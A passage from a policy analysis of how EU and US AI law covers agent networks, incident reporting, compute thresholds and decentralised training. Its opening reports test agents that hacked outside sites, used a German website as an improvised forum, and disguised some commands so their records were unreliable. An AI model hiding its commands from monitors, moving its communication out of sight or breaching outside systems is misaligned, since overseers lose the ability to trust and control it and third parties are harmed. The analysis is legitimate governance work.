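OpenAI writes that the early warning in May never reached the people who handled the July incident, so they didn't know how the agents were communicating. The records weren't entirely reliable either, because in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale.

METR's team had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyze and gave much of the work to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It estimates that the inquiry, which focused on a single week, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. A developer monitoring millions of customers' agents would have to do this kind of work continuously.

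Defenders of the current rules can fairly reply that the July agents were running in internal tests, not customers' accounts. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to find out what the models could do, and it has since put much more computing power into monitoring. Customers' agents may well get closer attention than the test agents did. But a developer has the most control over internal tests, and Reid and colleagues would class this network as the easiest kind to govern, since one organisation ran every agent.

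### What the law reached in July

The EU's duty to report serious incidents took effect in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce it. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this report, but that future incidents may not meet the test for mandatory reporting.

The RubyGems incident shows how that could happen. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that RubyGems stopped accepting new registrations for four days from 12 May and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said its agents had only been trying to reach the internet for harmless tasks. Independent security researchers made OpenAI's part in the incident public in September.

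A Commission spokesperson then confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report about RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the company also hadn't reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised forum. Companies must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the Act is unclear about how serious an incident has to be. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly, since the one incident it did report appears to be the worst.

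A narrow reading of the reporting rule is a particular problem for agent networks. A message board that agents improvise on somebody's website may do little damage, but a regulator would want to hear about it before a larger group of agents used one for something worse. The May events were early signs of the July attack, and such signs will usually go unreported under a rule that requires reports only after serious harm.

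American state laws covered even less. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a "critical safety incident" identically, required a report. Only the category for models that deceive their developers could apply, and only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

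Arnold and Llerena concluded that the answer was arguably no. They wrote in July, before METR's findings about disguised commands, which make the deception condition easier to meet. The catastrophic-risk condition is still hard to meet because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Even a mandatory report would have needed little more than a date and a short summary. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, but the suit is about liability, not a missing report.

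None of these rules depends on whether agents were working together. This made no difference in July, because OpenAI was the only developer involved and any duty to report could only fall on it. If the same 700 agents had belonged to five companies, each company might have concluded that its own share of the attack was too small to report.

### Models that are not yet on the market

It is harder to tell whether the Act applied to the main model at all. OpenAI never meant to release it, and the Act exempts research, testing and development on models that a company hasn't placed on the market or put into service. According to MLex (2026), the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. But it is unclear whether it still applies when a test meant to stay in a laboratory reaches the outside world.

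The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks lawmakers will have to update the Act if the exemption does cover such cases. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that nobody should read the exemption as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

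Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the problem arises because the Act regulates products, so its main concepts are about selling things and putting them into use. That approach works well for a model with customers but badly for one that only its developer uses, even if it is the company's most capable model.

The Commission's claim that the duties start with the pre-training run doesn't settle whether they cover a model that is never sold. If a company later sells the model, it makes sense to say that the duties covered its whole development. If it never does, the Commission also has to show that internal use is enough to trigger them. The Commission would have an easier case with the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, if European customers could already use that model.

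The dispute matters for agent networks because developers are likely to run the largest ones themselves. They have the strongest models before anyone else, and they can start tens of thousands of agents without needing a customer to pay for them. The most capable networks may therefore have the least certain legal position.

### Who enforces the duties

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and ask for access to them, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit with these powers had 36 staff. The first requests for information went to more than 30 companies.

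Experts disagree about whether the AI Office can keep models off the European market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that it cannot and that fines are its strongest power. Soares reports that since August the Office has been able to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, describes its powers similarly. Soares and Benifei are probably right about the law, but Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that in practice a developer can withdraw one model and carry on with another.

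So far the office has mostly asked questions. Before August, an official told Tech Policy Press that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In its first requests, the office asked developers how they protect models from security threats, whether they allow outside testing and how they monitor models after release. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

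By late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If the models are harder to monitor, the argument from concentration is weaker even for those that run entirely on their developers' servers.

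The same newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, supported by members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. The RubyGems case supports their objection, because the office still had no formal report months after the event, despite a duty to report to it.

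### How far the duties reach in each case

The Commission is mostly right about the case where one operator runs many copies of a regulated model. The developer has to consider how its model behaves in agents and alongside other AI systems, and it can test many copies together. If it also runs the network, it can see everything the agents do. Coverage is weaker for models that never reach the market, and the regulator depends on developers to notice and report problems. The EU could fix most of this by clarifying the testing exemption, defining a serious incident more precisely and hiring more evaluators, without creating a new category of regulated object.

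If a customer runs the network, the developer can still watch the requests to its model, unless the customer has downloaded the weights.

**One operator, several parties' sub-threshold models.** The duties cover almost none of the five-model example. The five developers must document their models, but they don't have to assess collusion, miscoordination or anything else in the code's chapter on systemic risk. The sixth company directs every agent, so Reid and colleagues would class it with OpenAI in July, as having control over the whole system. It could test and monitor the combination better than anyone else, but the Act doesn't require it to unless it sells the product for a high-risk use.

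The duties would cover more if the sixth company sent the hardest steps to a frontier model. That model's developer would have to take such uses into account, though it would see only the requests that reached its own servers. There is little evidence so far that weaker models can together match a frontier model, so most dangerous orchestrators will probably need one. Those that search software for known kinds of flaws may be an exception.

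When several operators run a network and none of them is in charge of it, the duties on frontier models cover some of the agents but not the network as a whole. A frontier developer must assess its own model's tendencies, but other agents may run on models below the regulatory threshold, on downloaded copies that nobody can monitor, or on models with no identifiable provider. No company has to assess what the agents do together, and each would report only what it could see.

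In the July investigation, METR could study more than 70,000 messages because the main board was on OpenAI's own server. The investigation would have been far harder if agents from five companies had met on a public website, as OpenAI's agents did on the German one. Each company would have had only its own agents' records, and the website's owner might have been able to see the whole conversation without knowing what it was or whom to tell.

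## Can the law stop developers from splitting capability to stay under a threshold?

In the five-model example, five companies each trained a mid-sized model and a sixth bought access to all of them, with none trying to escape a rule. But a developer that wanted to avoid the EU's extra duties could build much the same product by training several models below 10^25 operations and linking them.

Lawmakers could address developers who split capability to stay under a threshold. Laws on banking, takeovers and the environment already add together things that people have divided, and an AI rule could do the same for models that one company controls or that several companies plan together. Such a rule would fit badly where a company buys models on the open market or agents meet by chance, because nobody has split anything in those cases.

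### Routes under a training threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways a model's capability can rise while the compute counted toward a threshold stays low. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse an existing model to train a new one, expand a model by adding untrained parts, or spend more compute on inference. The Commission's guidelines on GPAI models, published after the paper, closed some of these gaps.

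The table shows how current rules treat each route. It also covers splitting one product among several models, which the paper does not discuss. The entries for California are inferences from SB 53's list of what to count.

| Route | Counted towards 10^25 in the EU | Counted towards 10^26 in California |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the original developer | Yes | Yes |
| Distillation (training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's output) | The student's training and the generation of private training text, but not the teacher's own training | The student's training |
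| Expanding an existing model | Yes, including the original model's training | Probably, as a material modification |
| Heavier inference for customers | No | No |
| Several linked models in one product | Each model separately | Each model separately |

Fine-tuning is now a small problem when one developer does all the training, because both laws add its later training to the original run. A gap remains in the EU when a different company does the extra work. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 8×10^24 operations and adds 2.5×10^24 of its own. The total, 1.05×10^25, is over the threshold. But the company has added less than a third of the original compute, so under the Commission's usual test it does not become the model's provider. The original developer normally isn't responsible for another company's changes either. The gap is narrow. In this example it covers only additions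 between 2×10^24 and about 2.7×10^24 operations, and the Commission could still decide that the changes were significant enough to make the company a provider.

Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning toward the threshold only when it uses more than 15 per cent of the original training compute. They base the figure on published scaling data, which show that a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. A 2 per cent reduction in error is about the smallest that can be distinguished from random variation, and it requires about 14.4 per cent more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144). Most fine-tuning uses less than 1 per cent, so the rule would exclude most of it. By the end of 2024, one public library held more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

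In experiments collected by Pistillo and Villalobos, expanding an existing model saved between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute needed to train a model of the same size from scratch. The European Commission now requires a developer that builds on existing weights to count the compute behind those weights, so nobody can hide an earlier run this way. But expansion still uses less compute in total. An expanded model that took 5×10^24 operations in total might match one that took 10^25 from scratch, so Pistillo and Villalobos propose halving the EU threshold for expanded models.

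They would also count heavy inference as training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations would normally use about 10^11 for each request. If its developer raised that to 10^14, they would count the model as having taken 10^26 operations to train. They admit that the exchange rate varies by task, and that regulators would struggle to monitor the hundreds of smaller models that could benefit from extra inference. Developers also have a reason to limit inference, since using more makes every request more expensive.

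These adjustments would make the rule depend on how a developer trained its model, and the estimates behind them are rough. For reused models, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a threshold ten times lower, or 10^24 in the EU. That would bring all five models in the example under the systemic-risk duties if their developers had used distillation. But tenfold is the top of the range of estimated savings. In one set of experiments they chart, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. They concede that few of these experiments set out to measure compute savings.

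### Distillation and linked models

Distillation is harder to handle because the large training run was for another model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommended that developers count the compute used to train the teacher model and noted that the Commission's draft guidelines counted it. The final guidelines leave it out. Counting it is difficult in practice, partly because a company that distills a competitor's model usually doesn't know how much compute was used to train that model.

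When a company distils a small model from a larger one, its duties depend on who owns the larger model. The Commission treats a developer's later work on its own model as part of that model, so a small version that a company distils from its own regulated model should carry the same duties, however little compute the distillation took. If the company distils another firm's model, it counts the compute used for its own training and for generating private training text, including text it later discards.

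Pistillo and Villalobos worry about a developer that trains a powerful teacher model, never releases it and sells only the student. If the student began with its own pre-training run, the Commission might consider it a separate model below the threshold. The law could still cover the teacher, because the guidelines say a company has placed a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product it supplies. Training the student may count as such a process, but the Commission has not settled this.

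The inconsistency is bigger when models are linked. Suppose the sixth company wants to combine the five models, and their designs are similar enough to merge. If it merges their weights into one model, the compute behind all five counts, for a total of 4×10^25. If it trains a new model on their answers, the count covers the new model's training and the generation of those answers. If it calls the five from an orchestrator, their compute isn't added together. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* also lists the Mixture-of-Agents approach among the methods that may challenge compute-based regulation.

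Even the compute that developers must count is hard to check. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of verifying them. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent. A developer that honestly reports 8×10^24 operations may therefore have used as many as 1.04×10^25, which is over the threshold.

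Casper and colleagues propose itemised, auditable accounts in which a developer lists each training activity and justifies whatever it leaves out. As a deterrent, the EU can also fine a developer that passes the threshold without notifying the Commission, and the developer's duties start when its model qualifies, even if the Commission finds out later.

### How other laws treat splitting

The closest precedent in EU law is Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act. The Act puts special duties on the largest online platforms, known as gatekeepers, and one of its thresholds is 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 13 forbids a company to divide its services, whether by contract, technical design or any other means, to stay below the thresholds. The prohibition depends on the company's purpose, and the Commission can demand information as soon as it suspects a split. Even if a company splits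 its services, the Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper. The Act treats a whole corporate group as one company, so setting up subsidiaries doesn't help, but the prohibition doesn't cover independent firms that happen to work together.

American banking law has two rules that address splitting cash transactions. First, banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and they must add up a customer's transactions on the same business day if they know about them, whatever the customer's reasons. Second, it is a crime to break up transactions to prevent a report, even if the money was legally obtained. Prosecutors have to show that the defendant knew about the reporting duty and meant to evade it, and they often rely on a pattern, such as a string of deposits just under the limit. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court also required proof that the defendant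 knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement the same year.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) adapts the banking term "structuring" to describe "compute structuring", in which a developer divides one training run among several cloud companies to avoid oversight. The cloud companies, like banks, would have to spot the splitting, but each would see only its own share of the run.

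EU environmental law covers project-splitting whatever the developer's motive. Certain projects need an assessment of their environmental effects before they get permission, and national governments may use size thresholds to decide which smaller projects need one. In 1999 the Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, partly because its thresholds for work such as peat extraction allowed developers to escape assessment by splitting projects. In 2004 it ruled against Spain, which had treated a 13-kilometre section of a much longer railway as a separate project. Authorities look at the combined effects, and when they decide whether a smaller project needs an assessment, they also consider other existing and approved projects, including those of unrelated owners.

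Takeover law deals with separate parties who cooperate. In Germany, an investor who gains 30 per cent of the votes in a listed company must normally offer to buy out everyone else. If two funds with 16 per cent each agree to take control together, the law adds their holdings and the rule applies to both. Under the EU's takeover directive the agreement can be tacit or unwritten, so a regulator can infer it from conduct such as coordinated purchases. The regulator must show that the funds cooperated to gain control, but not that they were trying to avoid the buyout rule. Companies in the same group automatically count as cooperating.

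A test based on avoidance would be the weakest choice for AI. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that companies generally want to grow, whereas compute is a cost they want to cut anyway. A developer accused of splitting a model to avoid regulation could reply, often truthfully, that smaller models were cheaper. The takeover test avoids this problem because a regulator has to prove cooperation rather than a wish to avoid regulation.

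### What an AI rule could say

In plain words, an equivalent rule might read:

> Several models count as one for a compute threshold if they regularly work together in one product or service and either the same company or group controls their development, or their developers agreed, openly or tacitly, to build them for joint use. Whoever controls or coordinates the models owes the duties.

The rule covers only models that are operated jointly, so it doesn't apply to companies that merely sell several models side by side. A regulator needs to prove either common control or common purpose. It doesn't need to prove that the developer was avoiding the threshold, although it could use evidence of avoidance to justify a larger fine.

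The total should create a presumption that a developer can contest, as under the current EU threshold. This total probably overstates what the models can do together, because their knowledge overlaps. A developer could submit an evaluation showing that the whole product falls well short of the most advanced models.

#### One company trains five linked models

The rule clearly covers this case. One company controls all five models and sells them as one product, so their separate counts of 8×10^24 are added together, for a total of 4×10^25.

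Even without new legislation, the European Commission could perhaps stop developers from splitting capability to stay under a threshold. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed treating each large pre-training run by a company as producing a "distinct model", though the office warned that its focus on pre-training was especially likely to change. The final guidelines use a broader idea of a model but still start from the pre-training run. The Commission could revise them to treat linked models as one, much as its draft on high-risk systems does for linked modules. A developer could then ask the Court of Justice whether the word "model" can be read that broadly.

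Evidence would be comparatively easy to get, since the company would have both the training plans and the orchestrator's code, and the AI Office can demand documents from developers.

The rule would add nothing when a company runs many copies of one model. The copies share a single training run, so a thousand of them have the same training compute as one.

#### Five companies work under contract

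Suppose five companies agree to each train a specialist model, such as one for software or legal work, sell the models as a set and share the revenue. None controls the others, but they have a common purpose and the models operate jointly. The rule adds up their compute and puts the duties on whoever coordinates the project. The Commission already takes a similar approach when a consortium commissions a single model from several organisations, usually treating the coordinator as the provider.

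Casper and colleagues propose defining a developer to include legal entities in a formal partnership, partly so that partners can't pass an unfinished open-weight model between them and each count only its own share of the training. Companies with only an informal understanding might escape this definition. The takeover test would cover them, but a regulator would have to infer the understanding from messages, joint planning or models that make commercial sense only together.

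Whether several companies count as one developer should depend on whether they agreed on what each would train. A contract alone can't be enough, because Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers, and complying with that duty shouldn't make them one developer.

#### An integrator buys on the open market

The sixth company operates the five models together, but it had no say in their development, and the five developers sell to anyone on standard terms. The developers have no common purpose and may not know of one another's part in the product. The rule therefore doesn't apply, but it would if the sixth company had commissioned the models or secretly owned two of the developers.

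Lawmakers could extend the rule so that control over joint operation is enough for it to apply. That would catch the sixth company, but it would turn a rule against splitting into a new duty on orchestrators, and total compute would be a poor trigger for that duty. Integrators often don't know how much compute their suppliers used, the total would change whenever they replaced a model, and it wouldn't measure what the orchestrator adds.

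#### Agents meet by chance

When agents from different operators find one another online and trade tasks, nobody plans or controls the group, and it may last only an afternoon. Even if a regulator could add up the agents' training compute, there would be no coordinator to place the duties on.

Environmental law comes closest to covering this case, because it considers the combined effects of unrelated projects. It can do so because each developer must ask for permission before building, which lets an authority look at neighbouring projects first. An agent can start work on the open internet without any such review. If operators deliberately set their agents to pursue a shared plan, they have a common purpose, and the rule could apply.

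### Would aggregation burden ordinary software firms?

Many products use more than one model. An email program might use one to summarise messages, another to translate them and a third to turn speech into text. If the law added up the training compute of every model in a product, two models trained with 8×10^24 operations each would exceed the EU threshold, and a small firm that had trained nothing could owe duties designed for frontier laboratories. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds as the best tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation, but adding up models this way would undermine that advantage.

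The main reply is that the rule proposed here excludes firms that buy models on standard terms. Takeover regulators faced a similar worry, that investors would stop talking to one another for fear of being treated as a group. The European Securities and Markets Authority published a list of activities on which shareholders can cooperate without being treated as a group for that reason alone. An AI regulator could publish a similar list covering standard access to models, open-weight downloads and ordinary technical support.

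Casper and colleagues would exclude the compute behind openly available models that a developer obtains for free, but would count the compute behind a resource that the same developer had released within, for example, the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model, download it again and leave the first half of the training out of its compute total.

Pistillo and Villalobos reply to the burden objection by arguing that few organisations would be affected. At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 had trained a model above 10^25 operations, and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. Fine-tuning a 10^26 model with 15 per cent of its original compute would cost more than $15 million, which few small firms could afford. This is a good answer for rules about training, but counts of developers don't measure how many software firms combine other companies' models. The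 number of developers has probably also grown since 2024.

Some burden would remain. A firm that commissions a custom model from a supplier might need a lawyer to determine whether the arrangement amounts to a common plan, and detailed compute accounts could expose trade secrets if they leaked. In his paper on inference, Ansari summarises an argument by Williams and colleagues that guidance and duties on the original model developers should come before direct regulation of the firms that adapt their models. A similar sequence would suit aggregation. The Commission could start with linked models from a single company, where evidence is easiest to get, and extend the rule to independent firms only if cases appear.

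Developers may rarely split capability just to stay under a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how developers could do this, but not a case where one did so to escape a legal duty. Developers will use distillation and fine-tuning regardless of the law because these methods save money. Dividing a product among several models is less attractive, since teams of models often do worse than the strongest model on its own. A company that can spend tens of millions of dollars on training would have to accept a weaker product to avoid evaluations and incident reports that probably cost far less.

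## Can compute rules reach decentralised training and inference?

A company can lower the compute that the law counts for each model by dividing a product among several models, but not by dividing one model's training run among many sites. The EU and California count all the operations used to train a model, wherever the machines are, so a run of 2×10^25 operations exceeds the EU threshold whether it takes place in one data centre or forty small offices.

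Spreading out a training run can still defeat the rules in practice, because a regulator may never learn of it or may not know whom to hold responsible. These two problems seldom occur together. If a company secretly spread a run over its own sites, the run would be hard to detect, but the company would clearly be responsible. Networks that train models on machines from volunteers or paid strangers recruit in public, so they are easy to find, but it is hard to say who is in charge. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* calls a run "distributed" when it spans several clusters and "decentralised" when a community contributes the machines.

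### What compute governance relies on

In a review of hardware-level measures, Ansari lists three reasons why governments find compute easier to control than data or algorithms. It is detectable because large training runs need buildings full of chips that draw a lot of power. It is excludable because few companies can make advanced chips and governments can restrict their sale. It is quantifiable because anyone with the records can count operations.

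Cloud companies supply much of the evidence. They already keep billing records of which chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power. Software trained on such records has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their activity, and its accuracy falls when training is spread among several cloud companies. Cloud companies can also check who their customers are, but they cannot see machines that a developer owns outright.

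Compute rules work best when the important training runs happen in a few very large data centres. The largest data centres host about 300,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used NVIDIA chip), according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That is less than 2 per cent of the world's AI compute, which Epoch AI puts at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The reach of compute rules therefore depends on whether developers can combine the many chips outside the largest sites.

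### How training over the internet works

In a data centre, many chips train copies of the same model on different text. At each step, every chip works out how the model's parameters should change, and the chips average their changes before continuing. Each exchange involves about as much data as the model itself. Epoch AI calculates that over home connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps), one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

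A method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, gets around this by making the exchanges rare. Douillard and colleagues published it in 2023, and most decentralised runs use some version of it:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each participant trains that copy alone, on its own share of the data, for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each participant subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, which gives a record of how far its copy has moved.
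4. The participants compress these records and send them to one another.
5. Everyone averages the records and applies the average to the old model, so that all copies are identical again. Then the next round begins.

If θ is the shared model and θ_r is participant r's copy after training alone, the record is Δ_r = θ − θ_r, and the new shared model is θ − α × (average of Δ_r). With α = 1 and no compression, the new shared model is the average of the participants' copies.

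DiLoCo's developers found that participants could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality. Compression can reduce the data further. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run whose participants exchanged records every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 numbers, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Most of what a participant left out went into its next record, so little was permanently lost. Together, less frequent exchange and compression cut the data by a factor of about 4,400 compared with a full exchange after every step.

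The main drawback of decentralised training is lower model quality. Copies that train separately diverge, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Going from one participant to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as one data centre for the same result.

Memory is another limit, because every participant in DiLoCo must hold the whole model, so each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that renting them costs about $50 an hour, and argues that although such a network is in principle open to anyone, almost nobody can join in practice.

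The alternative is to split the model itself, so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. A single consumer chip can then take part, but the machines have to communicate constantly. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, made this workable by compressing the traffic between layers about a hundredfold. They also had to cope with machines joining 669 times and leaving 607 times during their 40-day run. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes other obstacles at universities and companies, where firewalls and mismatched software are outside any single operator's control.

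### The simulation study

Nobody has trained a model over the EU compute threshold using decentralised training, so the evidence that it is possible comes from a simulation. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) imagines a rich developer that wants to train a large model without reporting it. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

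The conditions are deliberately hard. Each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents, the threshold above which one proposed international agreement would require owners to register their chips. The sites communicate at 100 Mbps, thousands of times slower than connections inside a data centre. The developer has 740 days, and inspectors are looking for it.

The simulator first estimates C, the number of operations the chips perform. It then multiplies C by η, which accounts for losses from rare exchanges, compression and drift, and by χ, which accounts for training a model that is too small for the compute spent on it. The product C × η × χ is the compute that would produce an equally good model in one data centre. The table gives both totals, with the operations performed calculated by dividing Rahman's target by η.

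| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Operations performed | Equivalent in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold, 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 2.7×10^25 | 6.4×10^24 |
| GPT-4, about 2.1×10^25 | 101 | $91 million | 8.1×10^25 | 7.8×10^24 |
| Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8×10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 2.5×10^26 | 1.2×10^25 |
| California's threshold, 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.5×10^26 | 2.1×10^25 |

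The target column accounts for η but not χ, and leaving out χ makes a large difference. In the GPT-4 case each site can hold only a 160-billion-parameter model, so the developer trains it on far more text than a model of that size can use well. The result is about as good as a model trained with 7.8×10^24 operations in one place, roughly the size of each model in the five-model example. Yet the chips have performed 8.1×10^25 operations, eight times the EU threshold. If regulators found such a run, the law would apply long before the model reached the capability expected at that threshold.

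The table doesn't support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can produce models as capable as those at the frontier. Even the 10^26-operation run, which uses $3.8 billion of hardware, produces a model equivalent to one trained with 2.1×10^25 operations, which was GPT-4's level in 2023. Rahman replies that χ is too harsh because developers like to overtrain small models, which are cheaper to run. This is fair for modest overtraining, but the four runs in the table overtrain by factors of 7 to 51.

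The narrower finding, that slow connections make training more expensive but don't prevent it, is better supported. At 100 Mbps, the hardware needed to reach 10^25 FLOP costs $31 million, about three times as much as in a single cluster. It costs the same at the average speed of an American home connection, and $13 million at 1,000 Mbps. The cost rises steeply only at very low speeds, reaching $2.8 billion at 10 Mbps.

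The simulator has several weak points, most of which Rahman lists:

- Its main efficiency factors come from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. The study extrapolates by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies.
- It assumes enough fresh text for any run. The largest would need tens of trillions of tokens without repetition.
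- All the sites finish each round at the same moment.
- The costs cover hardware only, though a developer with hundreds of sites also needs staff to install and maintain them.

The time limit matters most for today's laws. Rahman gets 740 days from the formula T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I), where the terms are the growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. When progress is fast, a long run is pointless because a later run on better chips will overtake it. Rahman assumes that a treaty has slowed progress drastically. At present rates the formula gives about four and a half months. To perform as many operations in that time, a developer would need more than five times the chips, and more still to make up for the extra drift. Rahman says that shorter runs would still be feasible, which is probably true, but getting past the EU threshold now would cost more than $31 million.

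### What networks have actually trained

The largest completed decentralised run seems to be Covenant-72B, which the start-up Covenant AI announced in March 2026. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that about 20 participants, each with eight B200 chips, trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. Rahman estimates that the run used 4.8×10^23 operations.

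The other figures in the table use the standard formula C = 6ND, where C is the number of training operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 is the sum of two operations per parameter for reading a token and four for learning from it. The last column compares each run with Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, 6.6×10^25 operations.

| Run | Developer | Parameters and tokens | Operations | Share of 10^25 | Share of GPT-5 |
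|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion, 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Consilience, first run on the Psyche network | Nous Research | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion, 500 billion | 2.6×10^22 | 0.3% | 0.04% |
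| Orion-100B | Macrocosmos | 100 billion, 1.1 billion | 7×10^20 | 0.007% | 0.001% |

Parameter counts can be misleading. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days and describes it as a test of the system. Orion's 48 chips, spread over five American data centres, worked about 65 per cent as fast as chips in one place. Pluralis-8B reached 63 per cent of a data centre's efficiency with mostly consumer hardware. Compute alone does not guarantee a capable model, as the first version of Consilience scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers.

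Announced plans also exceed results. BlockEden's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells services to blockchain developers, reported that the network behind Covenant-72B planned to train a trillion-parameter model in May. In August, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, the network produced a model with 10 billion parameters.

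### Who is responsible for a network's model?

Covenant AI appears to be the provider of Covenant-72B under the AI Act. It designed the run, prepared the data and published the model, while the participants' role was much like a cloud company's. The Commission usually treats the coordinator of a consortium as the provider, which also supports this reading.

The company's duties would be light for now, because it trained the model with far less than 10^25 FLOP and released it under an open licence. It would probably qualify for the open-source exemption from some of the paperwork. If a later model passed 10^25 FLOP, the company would lose that exemption and have to meet the systemic-risk duties for a model that anyone could already have downloaded.

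California's definition of a frontier developer fits less well, because it depends on how much computing power a person has used. If 500 people contributed equally to a run of 2×10^26 operations, each would have used 4×10^23. On a literal reading, the state would have to show that the organiser "used" the contributors' machines.

The Teutonic model's provider is harder to identify because nobody trained the model from beginning to end. For 70 days, independent contestants took the best version so far, trained it further and submitted the result. A new version replaced the old one only if it predicted text measurably better, which happened 203 times. A long chain of small improvements might never include one large enough to make its author a provider under the one-third rule. The organiser that publishes the winning version is the obvious candidate for provider, but a group could run such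 a contest without an organiser.

Some decentralised training runs rely on central components that a regulator could target to stop a run in progress. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, a large internet company, and a validator program chose whose updates counted in each round. In Agora, a single component, the Authorizer, admits every machine to the run, and Pluralis hosted the services that monitored the run and saved copies of the model. An order to Pluralis in the middle of that run would probably have ended it, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster.

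Such an order might not work for long. In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor, the blockchain network that had hosted its run. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control over a system that was presented as having no controller. If that is right, a regulator would know to contact Steeves. But BlockEden reports that contributors restarted Covenant AI's three projects from the published code without the company, so an order sent to Covenant AI in May would have reached an organisation that no longer ran them.

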